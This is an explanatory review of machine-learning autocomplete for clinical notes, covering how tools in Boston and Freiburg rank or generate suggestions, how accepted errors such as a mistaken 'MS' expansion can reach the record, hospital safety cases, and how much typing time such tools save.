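# Machine-learning autocomplete in clinical notes: time saved, errors accepted and how safety is assured

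## What autocomplete in clinical notes does, and what a safety case must show

Autocomplete in clinical notes is software that suggests the next medical term, or the rest of a sentence, while a clinician types into the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's computer system for patient notes, results, orders and history. It works much like the suggestions on a phone keyboard, but it can also draw on the patient's own record, and some systems attach a standard code to each term the clinician accepts. It is meant to save clinicians time. *Fast, Structured Clinical Documentation via Contextual Autocomplete* (Gopinath, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020), which describes one such tool built for an emergency department in Boston, starts from the observation that clinicians spend more time documenting than communicating with patients.

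If a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion, it becomes part of the record that other people and programs act on. A hospital that wants to use autocomplete therefore needs a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that it controls the system's known hazards well enough for a stated use.

### What a note is for

Clinicians began writing notes to keep track of a patient and to tell colleagues what they had done and thought. Notes now also serve readers the author will never meet. *Clinical documentation in the 21st century* (2015), a position paper of the American College of Physicians, points out that other parties have since added their own demands.

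In an emergency department, a triage nurse takes vital signs before the doctor arrives, writes a few lines on why the patient came (the triage note) and assigns a chief complaint, a short phrase such as "chest pain". The doctor then writes a longer note. According to *MedKnowts* (Murray, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021), which describes a note editor with built-in autocomplete, doctors may see up to 35 patients in a day and often don't know the patient they are writing about. The note's history of present illness describes the symptoms and any relevant past conditions. A review of systems lists symptoms by part of the body, and the medical decision-making section gives the possible diagnoses, the risks, and the tests and treatments the doctor chose. Some departments also employ scribes, who accompany the doctor and draft the note for the doctor to correct.

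The next clinician relies on all this, and so do people with no part in the care. In the United States, the price of the visit depends on the note. Since January 2023, the billing code for an emergency visit has been based on medical decision making alone (American College of Emergency Physicians, *2023 Emergency Department Evaluation and Management Guidelines*, 2022), but coders and auditors still read the history to judge how complex the problem was. The note is also a legal record, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the person responsible for the service to authenticate each entry. *Patient Medical Records in the Emergency Department* (American College of Emergency Physicians, 2022) lists the identity of whoever entered the data among the items emergency physicians want in the record. Identifying that person is awkward when a model proposed the words and a doctor accepted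 them with a keystroke.

Researchers and programmers are the last to use a note, sometimes years after it was written. Gopinath and colleagues developed their tool on records of 273,000 emergency visits, so an error in an old note can affect the model's suggestions for a new one. A colleague on the next shift can ask the author what an abbreviation meant, but software processing a decade of notes has only the text and any codes recorded with it.

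### Three kinds of tool

*Term autocomplete* offers a ranked list of medical terms that match what the clinician has begun to type. In the Boston tool, typing "ht" can bring up hypertension, because doctors abbreviate it "htn". The doctor picks it from the list or carries on typing.

*Inline continuation* suggests, in grey text, how the current sentence might continue. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of one such tool at the university eye clinic in Freiburg, Germany, where it helped junior doctors write the closing part of discharge letters. In the paper's example, the doctor starts a sentence about the examination, and the software uses findings already in the record to continue it with a metallic foreign body in the cornea. The doctor can accept the grey text word by word, accept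 the whole sentence, or type over it.

A *whole-draft tool* writes a complete note, letter or summary for the clinician to edit. Ambient scribes are whole-draft tools that work from the recorded conversation. After a clinician talks with a patient about chest pain, for example, the scribe drafts the history, examination and plan for the clinician to correct and sign. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied an ambient scribe in 14 emergency departments of a US health system in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*.

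Results from one kind of autocomplete carry over only partly to another, because doctors have to check each kind differently. With a term list, the doctor usually has a word in mind and is looking for it. Most terms on the list are wrong for the patient, but they do no harm unless the doctor picks one. A grey continuation may contain something the doctor had not yet thought of, so the doctor has to check whether it is true. With a whole draft, the doctor also has to notice what is missing, which is harder.

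Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-assisted medical documentation* that clinicians may struggle to find errors in large blocks of machine text. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They did find that short completions can be unsafe too. They had a general-purpose language model complete the plan in 20 unfinished eye-clinic notes, as an autocomplete function might, and judged six of the completions unsafe. For one patient, the doctor had planned to remove a tube in the operating theatre, but the model proposed a return visit in six months. A clinician could miss this kind of error because a six-month review is ordinary in an eye-clinic plan. The model, Llama 3.3, dates from 2024 and had no special training for the task, so the rate of unsafe completions is weak evidence about current tools.

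In Freiburg, a senior physician reviewed every letter the junior doctors wrote, whether or not they had used the software, and sent it back if it needed changes. A hospital without this review cannot assume that the Freiburg results apply to it.

There is little direct evidence on autocomplete itself. Studies of whole drafts help show how clinicians treat machine text, but error rates for ambient scribes can't be assumed to apply to autocomplete term lists. In *The digital scribe*, Coiera, Kocaballi and colleagues (2018) warned that clinicians might accept both suggestions and finished documents without checking them. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it.

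### Codes, and the two meanings of "MS"

Gopinath and colleagues quote the line "pt w/ h/o MS" from a real emergency note, meaning a patient with a history of MS. A cardiologist may read "MS" as mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, while other doctors read it as multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. A human reader can often tell which is meant from the rest of the note, but a program does better with a code for the condition.

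Two large standard medical vocabularies, UMLS and SNOMED CT, supply the codes. They assign one code to each clinical concept (a medical meaning, however it is worded) and list its synonyms and abbreviations. "Hypertension" and "htn" therefore share a code, but "MS" has at least two because it can stand for different concepts.

Software can automatically label words in a note with a code, either as the clinician enters them or afterwards. When a clinician accepts a suggestion from a list, that choice determines the concept. When the clinician types freely or pastes, a program can match the text against the vocabulary afterwards, but the match may be ambiguous. "Pt", for instance, can stand for patient, physical therapy or prothrombin time, a clotting test. MedKnowts, the editor that Murray and colleagues describe, uses both methods. It puts a dotted border around terms it has recognised by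 matching, and the user can click to choose when several meanings fit.

Term autocomplete may make notes safer, whatever its effect on speed. A doctor who writes "MS" knows which disease they mean, and choosing the full term from the list records that meaning before it is lost.

A wrong selection becomes harder to see. The Boston tool keeps the doctor's own vocabulary, so a doctor who uses "htn" gets "htn" in the note. If the same rule applies to "MS", a doctor who picks the wrong line sees the same two letters as if they had picked the right one. MedKnowts colours terms by type, but both diseases that "MS" can stand for are conditions, so the colour would match too. A card that opens beside the note, headed with the common name of the concept, might reveal the mistake if the doctor looks at it.

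### From suggestion to harm

Suppose a doctor is typing the history of a woman with multiple sclerosis who has come in after a fall. A wrong autocomplete suggestion would have to get through several steps before it could hurt her.

1. *Shown.* The tool puts mitral stenosis at the top of the list.
2. *Accepted.* The doctor, typing fast, takes the top line.
3. *Signed.* The doctor rereads the note, or doesn't, and signs it.
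4. *Labelled.* The record now holds the code for mitral stenosis. Some tools attach it at the moment of acceptance, and they may also copy the term into later sections such as past medical history, so that one slip appears twice.
5. *Read.* Another doctor, or a program that looks for patients with valve disease, finds the entry and acts on it.

Someone can catch the error at each step, and presumably most errors are caught, but one in London got through most of the steps. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that a man without diabetes was invited to diabetic screening. An AI-written summary in his record listed diabetes, suspected heart disease and a hospital address that did not exist. According to the version of the story carried by the charity Patient Safety Learning, the entry dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it described chest pain and probable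 angina and did not mention tonsillitis. NHS officials called the incident a one-off human error. The tool wrote whole drafts, and a tool that only suggests terms from a list would be very unlikely to invent an address. But the last two steps would be the same with any tool, because the screening invitation depended on what the record contained, not on how it got there.

The patient noticed the error. Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, has collected further errors by AI scribes, and The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives examples, such as a drug swapped for one with a similar name and an instruction to continue taking Prozac that the doctor had never given. These reports show that clinicians sometimes sign notes containing such errors, but they cannot give an error rate because they don't count the notes that were correct.

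### Hazard, control, evidence, residual risk

A *hazard* is a way the system could contribute to harm. Its description needs to be specific enough to act on, such as "a doctor accepts the suggestion 'mitral stenosis' for a patient with multiple sclerosis, and a later clinician treats her as a heart patient", rather than "the AI might be wrong".

A *control* is anything that makes the hazard less likely or less harmful. For example, the list could show the full name beside each abbreviation. The software could withhold suggestions for diagnoses where a mix-up would be dangerous, or a second doctor could review the note.

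*Evidence* is the reason to believe that a control works. Showing the full name on the screen doesn't ensure that doctors in a hurry read it, so the hospital has to measure whether they do. For example, it can plant wrong suggestions in test cases and measure the pass-through rate, which is the share that remain in the signed note.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the controls in place. It is never zero, so somebody has to decide whether the tool's benefits justify it.

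England's health service already asks for safety cases. The mandatory standards described in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* cover makers of health software and the organisations that deploy it, and they apply to electronic patient records. The maker's report must list the risks the maker has identified and the controls it has built in. NHS guidance for deploying organisations adds that the report must also list any controls the maker has transferred to someone else. For autocomplete, the transferred controls deserve the closest reading, because a control such as "the clinician checks each suggestion" passes from the maker to the hospital and then to a doctor who may be tired.

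Even a low error rate can add many wrong codes to a hospital's records. In a live test of the Boston tool, one physician wrote 40 notes averaging 8.38 coded terms each. The hospital where Murray and colleagues later ran MedKnowts treats 55,000 patients a year. At one note per patient, that is roughly 460,000 coded terms a year. If one in a thousand were wrong (an invented figure), the record would gain about 460 wrong codes annually. Whether that is tolerable depends on which codes are wrong, who reads them, and how many errors the notes contained before autocomplete.

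### The notes that autocomplete would replace

No hospital has error-free notes to compare autocomplete with. Clinicians type, dictate, fill in templates and copy forward the previous day's text, and all of these methods introduce errors. For example, Coiera and colleagues noted in 2018 that dictation software makes more errors than human transcriptionists.

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) gives the most direct measurement in emergency care of how closely notes match what happened. Observers shadowed nine resident physicians through 180 patient encounters and made audio recordings. The physicians believed the study was about how they spent their time. The researchers could confirm only 38.5% of the body systems that the notes listed as reviewed with the patient, and 53.2% of those listed as examined,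 counting only examinations that an observer could have verified. Using scribes made little difference to how much of the notes could be confirmed.

Those figures sound worse than they are, partly because more than half of the notes contained a blanket statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that statement, they confirmed 54.2% of the systems recorded as reviewed. The unsupported entries were also concentrated in the parts of the examination least relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, 27 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations had no support in the observations, compared with 3 of 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitourinary system. The data date from 2016 to 2018, when US billing rules still rewarded a long history and examination, so a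 department today may have a different baseline.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, analysed 60,127 progress notes from one intensive care unit and found that half the text in residents' notes was copied. A single reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 of those notes against orders, results and medication records, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. Most were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Others were false statements, such as a note that listed a sedating drug as on hold while the patient was still getting it. The reviewer did not check freshly typed text, so the study doesn't show how often it contains similar errors.

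A fair comparison of errors needs the same department, the same sections of the note and weighting for severity. Without weighting, a false stock phrase about a normal ear examination and a false diagnosis of heart disease each count as one error, though only the diagnosis is likely to change a patient's treatment. The comparison also has to include what the tool displaces, such as text copied forward from earlier notes. Kashiouris and colleagues found copied-forward content in 9.4% of notes written with the ambient scribe and 18.3% of the rest. That difference may reflect a gain in accuracy, but the study can't establish one, because clinicians chose which notes to use the scribe for and the researchers did not measure whether the notes were correct.

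## How a suggestion is produced while the clinician types

Before the doctor starts typing, the Boston tool ranks the medical terms in its vocabulary by how likely the doctor is to write them. It bases the ranking on the triage note, the chief complaint, the vital signs and, for 74% of visits, older notes, all of which the hospital has when the patient leaves triage. Once the doctor starts typing, the tool only has to determine when to show the list and which terms match the letters so far.

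The ranking matters because the record contains far more than belongs in the new note. Gopinath and colleagues found a median of 65 distinct conditions in a patient's past notes, but emergency doctors wrote down an average of five of them.

### What the Boston model learned from old notes

A model needs examples of what doctors wrote before to predict which terms a doctor will write. The team had notes from 273,000 visits by about 140,000 patients, but the notes were free text, so the team first had to find the medical terms in them. It used dictionary lookup, in which software compares each note with the names and synonyms in UMLS and records every match. Lookup took 0.8 seconds for 100 notes, while two established programs for medical text took 19.5 and 37 seconds and a compact language model took 489 seconds. The team had no hand-labelled notes to test against, so it judged by inspection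 that lookup lost little accuracy.

The researchers then dropped every concept that appeared fewer than 50 times, which left 8,678. They merged concepts that mean the same thing to an emergency doctor, such as hyperlipidaemia and raised LDL cholesterol, to get a vocabulary of 940 entries. Finally, they sorted related entries, such as "depression", "severe depression" and "chronic depression", into 227 groups. The model makes its predictions for groups, so its predictions for a rare condition can use what it has learned from more common conditions in the same group.

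Some errors enter at this stage. If an ambiguous abbreviation such as "MS" almost always has one meaning in emergency notes, the software assumes that meaning. Otherwise, it ignores the abbreviation. If a woman has multiple sclerosis and her old notes only use "MS", the history given to the model may therefore omit her disease or list the wrong one.

The software can also mishandle negation. It looks for words such as "no" and "denies" and marks the terms that follow as absent, but the published version of the rule stops at the word "and". In "denies diabetes and hypertension", it would mark only diabetes as absent, so hypertension could enter the patient's history.

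### Ranking the terms for one patient

For past conditions, the tool uses a small neural network with two branches. One branch takes the triage note as counts of about 22,000 words and word pairs, weighted so that those found in most notes count less. The other takes 227 ones and zeros, each showing whether a group of conditions appears anywhere in the patient's older notes. Each branch has a single layer of artificial neurons. The network joins their outputs, and a final layer turns them into 227 numbers between 0 and 1.

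Each number estimates P(b | T, H), the probability that condition group b is relevant given the triage text T and the history H. In training, the correct answer for each visit was the set of groups mentioned in the doctor's note, so the network learned to predict which conditions doctors record, and these can differ from the conditions patients have.

The software then turns the group scores into a list of terms with a simple sort. Terms that appear in the patient's older notes go first. Among those, terms from higher-scoring groups go above terms from lower-scoring ones. If two terms tie, the more common one goes first. This last rule probably puts "depression" above "severe depression" when the patient's record doesn't favour either, so a doctor in a hurry may choose the less specific term even when they know the depression is severe.

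Gopinath and colleagues also looked at which words in the triage note raised a group's score. For heart failure they found "chf", "chest" and "sob" (shortness of breath). For dementia the list included "fell", "home" and "son", presumably because relatives often bring in people with dementia after a fall. That association is sensible across thousands of visits, but the fact that a woman's son drove her to the hospital is poor evidence that she has dementia.

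The software ranks symptoms with a simple count, without a neural network. It finds the vital sign that is furthest from normal for the hospital's patients and puts it in a category, such as a heart rate above 100 beats a minute. It then looks up how often doctors recorded each symptom for earlier patients with the same chief complaint and the same category. This count ranked symptoms better than the two learned models the researchers also tried. They left the patient's older notes out of the ranking because notes from earlier visits are little help in predicting today's symptoms.

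If the triage nurse picks the wrong chief complaint, the doctor therefore gets a symptom list that suits a different kind of patient. The counts also carry over any bad habits in the old notes. Berdahl and colleagues could confirm only a minority of the body systems that emergency notes listed as reviewed, and a tool trained on notes like those will offer symptoms that doctors record out of routine.

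The system uses its simplest method, ranking by frequency, for laboratory tests and medications. This works nearly as well as more complex methods for tests, because there are few of them, but it can rank a drug the patient took for years and has stopped above one she began last week.

### When the list opens

Showing a list of suggestions after every letter would be too disruptive, so the tool has to predict when the clinician is about to enter a medical term. It also has to predict the type of term, because conditions, symptoms, tests and medications are ranked separately.

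The 2020 version uses hand-written rules to decide when to show suggestions and in what order. Each section of the note has a default order. In the history of present illness, conditions come first, then symptoms, medications and tests, while in the physical examination symptoms come first. Certain phrases open the list and override the default. "History of" puts conditions at the top, and "presents with" puts symptoms there. Healthcare Innovation's *Beth Israel ED Experiments With Auto-Fill EHR Documentation Tool* (2020) describes a demonstration in which typing "sh" brought up shortness of breath. The list stays available after a comma, "and" or "or", and after a term the doctor has accepted. Any other word closes it. If the list doesn't open when the doctor needs it, typing a slash opens it.

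These rules don't distinguish the patient's conditions from a relative's. If a doctor typed "family history of diabetes in mother", the words "history of" would prompt the tool to suggest conditions, and the doctor could choose diabetes. The sentence would be correct, but the tool could not record that the diabetes was the mother's. Gopinath and colleagues list this as a problem to address in a later version.

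### From "ht" to a coded "htn"

The paper's appendix describes an invented patient, a 66-year-old woman with pain in the upper right abdomen and a dry cough. She also has high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, which her doctor abbreviates to "htn" and "dmii". Suppose her older notes mention both conditions.

The network has scored all 227 groups before the doctor begins the note, and hypertension and diabetes are in the favoured part of the patient's list because they are in her record. When the doctor types "History of", the software opens the list with conditions first. The doctor then types "h" and "t", and after each letter the software removes terms that have no name or abbreviation starting with the letters typed so far. "Hypertension" doesn't start with "ht", but its abbreviation "htn" does, so it stays. The list shows "htn" in black with the general name, hypertension, in grey.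 When the doctor selects that line, the software inserts "htn" into the sentence and attaches the UMLS code for hypertension. The list remains available after the doctor types "and", so "dm" can bring up diabetes in the same way.

Typing two letters and pressing a key to accept the term takes as many keystrokes as typing "htn", so the doctor saves no effort here but does gain the code. Autocomplete saves keystrokes on longer terms.

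The grey name also gives the doctor the best chance to notice a wrong choice between the two meanings of "MS", because afterwards only the abbreviation remains in the sentence.

### Why speed limited the design

Gopinath and colleagues ran their neural network once per patient and used rules, which took about 0.2 milliseconds, for everything that had to happen between keystrokes. They had considered using a small neural network to open the list of suggestions, but sending the text to a server and waiting for the reply took 250 milliseconds or more even under good conditions, and responses slower than about 100 milliseconds no longer feel instant.

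A doctor who types 40 words a minute presses a key roughly every 250 milliseconds. If the server took about that long to respond, its suggestions for "h" would arrive as the doctor typed "t" and would already be out of date. Google managed to run a language model for Gmail's suggestions, but it needed custom hardware and a great deal of supporting infrastructure.

The network runs only once, so the Boston ranking doesn't change as the note grows. A doctor who has just entered atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, is quite likely to mention a blood thinner next, but the tool doesn't rank blood thinners any higher as a result. It also can't use anything the patient tells the doctor after triage, which is often the most useful information in the visit.

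Another option is to make suggestions after the clinician has finished writing, which removes the pressure on speed but can't save any typing in the note itself. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* describes MiADE, a system in live use at a large hospital, which analyses the note when the clinician saves it and then suggests diagnosis codes. Its developers name suggestions during typing as a possible next step.

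### How MedKnowts changed the trigger

Murray and colleagues tried three ways of opening the list. In their earliest prototype, the user had to type a slash. The physician and scribes disliked this because they had to know in advance whether the system recognised the next word, and if it didn't, they had to go back and delete the slash. The 2020 version used rules to open the list without a slash, but punctuation and word boundaries often triggered it when nobody wanted it, and the list often lacked the term the user was after.

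The team then replaced the rules with a one-dimensional convolutional network, a small neural network that slides along the text and responds to patterns of neighbouring words. It can therefore detect phrases that nobody had written a rule for. It predicts whether to open the list and which type of term to put first. This kind of model had looked too slow a year earlier, but after optimisation this one was fast enough, taking about 18 milliseconds on average, close to the time a screen takes to refresh.

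The network's precision, the share of list openings at which the user wanted to type a medical term, was 43%, compared with 7% for the rules. This is a large improvement, though 57% of the network's list openings were still unwanted. An unwanted list is mainly a distraction, but it also gives the user another chance to accept something by accident.

Precision doesn't count the times when the user wanted the list but it didn't open. For those cases, Murray and colleagues brought back the slash as an option. Typing a slash alone opens the list, "/l" limits it to laboratory tests, and "/m" limits it to medications. The filters should also prevent some mistakes, since a user who has asked for medications can't pick a disease.

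MedKnowts can insert results as well as names. The user picks a test, then a time period, and then a single value or a summary such as the range and average. This avoids copying errors but allows a new kind of error, where the user inserts a real result from the wrong time period.

### The errors a ranked list invites

The Boston tool ranks any condition in the patient's older notes above every condition missing from them, however strongly the triage note points to something new. It also treats a diagnosis from last month the same as one from nine years ago, because the history branch records only whether a condition group appears. The researchers also tested a model that used the number of days since the last mention. They had good reason to prefer the two-branch network, which ranked conditions better overall, but it leaves old and doubtful diagnoses near the top of the list.

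Suppose someone wrote "mitral stenosis" by mistake in the record of the woman with multiple sclerosis. When the doctor types "m" at her next visit, the wrong disease is among the favoured terms. MedKnowts would also show the words "in patient medical record" beside it, as it does with terms it has found there. That label is useful and true, but a doctor could easily take it as confirmation of the diagnosis, when it shows only that somebody wrote the diagnosis down. If the doctor accepts the term, the new note repeats the mistake under a new date and the doctor's own name.

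Favoring the existing record does not help the tool suggest a new condition. For conditions missing from the record, Gopinath and colleagues found that their tool did about as well as a list sorted by how common each condition is.

The ranking also helps little when patients have no older notes at the hospital, which is the case in about a quarter of visits and is when the doctor knows least about them. For these patients, the network saved less than one keystroke per condition compared with the frequency list, while it saved between 1.4 and 2.6 when the record already mentioned the condition. The list can still suggest questions to ask, based on the triage note, but its suggestions are guesses based on patients who arrived with similar complaints.

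Rare diseases can be missing from the model's vocabulary, which excludes any concept that appeared fewer than 50 times in the old notes. The doctor must then type the term out or choose a similar one. Choosing a similar term is dangerous because it looks like a successful search.

A ranked list, however, is usefully limited to known medical terms that match what the doctor has typed, so it can't contain an invented finding, dose or follow-up date.

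### How the Freiburg tool continues a sentence

The Freiburg tool uses a language model rather than a list of terms. The model takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Peter Liu's *Learning to Write Notes in Electronic Health Records* (2018) proposed that a model trained to predict the next token could suggest the next word or sentence as a clinician typed a note. To keep the input short enough to process, Liu gave the model only the 24 hours of records before the note, so a diagnosis from the previous year was missing unless someone had repeated it in that period. *Clinical Predictive Keyboard using Statistical and Neural Language Modeling* (Pavlopoulos and Papapetrou, 2020) tested models that predicted one word at a time in radiology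 reports, and the best model was right about half the time.

The Freiburg team wanted to suggest whole sentences while keeping patient data inside the hospital. In *Viability of Open Large Language Models for Clinical Documentation*, Heilmeyer, Böhringer and colleagues (2024) compared several openly available models of about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model produces. These models were small even for 2024, as GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. The team tuned each model on records of roughly 80,000 visits to its own eye clinic, using eight consumer graphics cards.

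To fit the work onto those cards, they used QLoRA, which compresses the original model to 4 bits per number, leaves those numbers unchanged and trains only a small set of additional ones. They used the saved memory for longer inputs. The compressed model did slightly better than the uncompressed version, and the researchers think the extra context more than made up for the lost precision.

The winning model was trained mainly for German. It divides German text into up to 30% fewer tokens than LLaMA, the best-known alternative, so more of the record fits into the input and the model runs about twice as fast. For hospitals outside the English-speaking world, the language a model was trained for may matter more than how well known it is.

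Each training example was one visit. The researchers joined all the fields of the record into one text, in the order they appear on the clinic's screens, and put a label such as "History" or "Pressure Measurement" before each. Fields without an entry stayed empty. The doctor's closing text, which covers the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, came after a special marker. The model learned to produce this closing text from the rest of the record.

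In the live tool, the suggestion must also continue what the doctor has typed, and the model stops generating at the end of the sentence. Speed still matters, but less than in Boston, because the doctor can keep typing while the model works. As a result, doctors never see some suggestions in full. Heilmeyer and colleagues report that doctors accepted 30.9% of suggestions on average, but caution that this is a share of all the suggestions generated, not just those doctors read.

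### Fluent sentences without support

Before the live trial, two senior physicians judged 102 complete closing texts from the Freiburg model, and at least one of them rejected seven. Three of the seven repeated text in a loop. One of these gave an instruction about eye ointment 26 times, an error no doctor would miss. The repetition was all in one sentence, so a rule that stops at the full stop would not by itself have ended it. Another text was blank because the patient's appointment had not taken place. The other three had content errors: a missing main diagnosis, a gap in the treatment advice and a wrong follow-up date.

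The wrong follow-up date is the most worrying of these, because it reads just like a correct one. In early experiments, Heilmeyer and colleagues also saw models continue the clinical data instead of summarising it, in effect inventing more facts about the visit. They tried to prevent this by forcing every text to begin with a standard opening phrase, but the results got slightly worse.

The model behind the live tool calculates a likely next token from its input and what it learned in training. It has no separate step in which it looks up a finding and copies it. The team describes the tool as finding relevant details in the record and working them into the doctor's sentence, which is probably a fair account when the record contains those details. When it doesn't, the model will still produce a likely continuation.

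This matters most for follow-up. The diagnosis and findings are often in the record by the time the doctor writes the closing text, but the decision to see the patient again in two weeks may exist only in the doctor's head. The model can then suggest only what colleagues usually wrote for similar patients. In the researchers' automated comparison, the chosen model's text agreed with doctors' own letters least often on follow-up. A current model would very likely avoid the loops, but it still couldn't retrieve a decision that nobody had entered in the record.

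The eye-clinic experiment by Satheakeerthy and colleagues gives some idea of what such sentences look like. It used a general-purpose model that had not been trained on the clinic's letters. For one glaucoma patient, the doctor had continued two kinds of eye drop unchanged, including Travatan, and added a third. The model proposed raising Travatan to twice a day. For another, the doctor had restarted two drugs and asked for a review in four weeks, and the model's plan was "Continue. Monitor response." This is hard to call false, but it omits the names of the drugs and the date of the review, which the next clinician needs.

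In three of the 20 cases, the researchers had to type the beginning of a word to get a usable suggestion. For one patient, typing "D" led the model to propose discharge, which was also the doctor's plan. For another, they typed the abbreviation for eye ointment and the first four letters of an antibiotic's name. The model completed the name and added how often to use it, but left out which eye to treat, for how long, and when the patient should come back. They judged that plan unsafe.

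Satheakeerthy and colleagues also describe errors that their small experiment would not have detected. A suggestion may propose a six-month review, which can be normal for glaucoma but too late for a patient who often forgets the drops. It may also overlook an interaction between two diseases, or follow standard advice that has changed since the training text was written. They propose these as categories to investigate and give no rates, but all three errors would be hard to spot in a grey half-sentence suggestion that otherwise fits.

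The Freiburg interface shows every suggestion in the same grey, whether the words repeat a finding from the record or are just typical of such letters. A label like the one in MedKnowts would be harder to add here because one sentence can contain both kinds of text.

### Inline tools since 2025

Epic, a large American supplier of record systems, released AI Charting, an ambient scribe that also prepares orders, in February 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live*. *AI Text Assistant* (Nord, 2025), a University of California user guide, describes an Epic assistant inside the text box. The clinician selects existing text, and the assistant summarises it, changes its tone or format, or corrects the spelling. Neither of these recent features continues a sentence as the clinician types. The text assistant's summaries can drop a qualification that the clinician included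 on purpose.

*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer design closest to Freiburg's. The prototype suggests the next part of a chest X-ray report in grey, and the radiologist accepts it with the Tab key. Three radiologists tried it on 50 archived X-rays, so nobody has yet used it on live patients. The model uses the image, a short list of findings that a separate component detects in the image, and the report so far. Suggestions appear within a second, which would be too slow for a list that has to update with each letter but is tolerable for a phrase that the radiologist can wait for or ignore.

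This tool adds words only while the model gives the next one a probability above 0.5, then leaves the radiologist to continue, whereas Freiburg's runs on to the end of the sentence. Short suggestions should be easier to check than long ones. The threshold is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though, because the probability measures how predictable a word is, not whether the finding is on the X-ray. Many reports state that there is no fluid around the lungs, so a model can give those words a high probability without much help from the image.

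Pellegrini and colleagues tested how much the suggestions depended on the X-ray image. They found that the image clearly influenced the suggestions, but that the wording of the report so far and general language patterns also affected them. They warn that with poor images, such as those from portable machines in intensive care, the tool may suggest plausible text with too little basis in the X-ray.

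The radiology tool bases each suggestion on the report so far, including accepted words, so one mistake can also lead to others. If a radiologist accepts "left" where the shadow is on the right, the next suggestion will probably be consistent with that error. In the Boston system, a wrong term in the note doesn't affect the next suggestion, because the ranking was fixed before the doctor began.

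## How much time autocomplete saves

Autocomplete cut typing sharply in both Boston studies that counted keystrokes in live use. Fewer keystrokes may not save time, because doctors still have to notice a list of suggestions, read it and choose a line, and neither study timed those steps. Researchers have measured writing speed directly for tools that continue whole phrases, in the Freiburg eye clinic and in an experiment with chest X-rays. Some users got faster and others did not.

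### Keystrokes

Triage nurses in the Boston emergency department had autocomplete before the doctors did. Greenbaum, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *Improving documentation of presenting problems in the emergency department*, compared 279,231 visits from before and after the hospital changed how nurses enter the chief complaint. The hospital introduced a new vocabulary of standard complaints, autocomplete that ranked them by probability, and a list of the five most likely complaints to pick from. The average number of keystrokes per complaint fell from 11.6 to 0.6.

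An average below one means that nurses usually picked a suggestion without typing anything, and presumably that a click doesn't count as a keystroke. The three changes were introduced together, so the study can't isolate the effect of autocomplete. According to *Artificial Intelligence Technologies Supporting Nurses' Clinical Decision‐Making*, a systematic review, 32 months of development also separated the two periods, and the department may have changed in other ways in that time.

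Greenbaum and colleagues estimated that the nurses' typing time fell from 92.5 hours a year to 4.8. The department sees about 55,000 patients a year, so the saving is just under 6 seconds per patient, or a quarter of an hour a day for the whole department. Both annual estimates work out at about half a second per keystroke, so the researchers seem to have multiplied keystrokes by a fixed time and allowed nothing for reading the suggestions. The gain in data quality is more impressive. Nurses recorded the complaint in standard terms for 26.2% of patients before the change and 97.2% afterwards, and reviewers rated the later entries as more complete.

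A doctor's note is a harder test for autocomplete than a chief complaint. In the live test of the Boston tool, one physician wrote 40 notes over two shifts. Keystroke burden, the number of keys pressed before the wanted term is in the note, averaged 4.32 with autocomplete and 11.85 without. Gopinath and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about 67%, but their averages give 64%. The reduction for conditions alone, from 13.08 to 4.34, is 67%. The reduction was smallest for symptoms, from 8.50 to 4.53, probably because words like "cough" are already short.

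These figures depend on one person's habits, since a doctor who abbreviates saves less by using a list. They are also a poor measure of what machine learning adds, because most of the saving comes from having a list at all. At its best, the learned ranking saved an average of only 2.6 more keystrokes per condition than a list sorted by frequency.

### From keystrokes to minutes

The physician's notes contained an average of 8.38 coded terms, and the physician entered 53% of them, or about 4.4 per note, through autocomplete. Each saved 7.5 keystrokes, for a total of 33 per note. At 0.25 seconds per keystroke, the pace of someone typing about 40 words a minute, autocomplete saved 8 seconds per note. A doctor who sees 35 patients in a day would save about 5 minutes.

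The time saved depends heavily on typing speed. At half a second per keystroke, the rate implied by the nurses' figures, the same doctor would save 10 minutes.

The saving is small because medical terms are a small part of a note. The median older note in the hospital's records was 301 words long, or roughly 1,800 keystrokes, so saving 33 keystrokes cuts typing by less than 2%. Even a perfect tool that inserted all 8.38 terms with no typing would save only about 100 keystrokes, or 25 seconds, per note. Better ranking can't save more than that, so a tool that does must also write the words between the terms, as inline continuation does.

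The calculation also leaves out the other 47% of the coded terms. The physician typed these, and the software then recognised them and offered a code to confirm. If each confirmation takes a second (an assumption, since nobody timed it), the confirmations use up about 4 of the 8 seconds. They are needed for coding rather than for autocomplete, but they still take the physician's time.

### The cost of reading suggestions

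Research on ordinary typing gives good reason to doubt that saving keystrokes saves time. In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, Quinn and Zhai (2016) had people copy text using a mobile keyboard that always showed suggestions, never showed them, or showed them only when they passed a probability threshold. When suggestions appeared more readily, people pressed fewer keys and liked the keyboard better, but on average took longer to enter the text.

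One drawback of suggestion lists is that they take visual attention. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) points out that people typing on a phone already divide their attention between the keyboard and the text, and that a list adds one more thing to look at.

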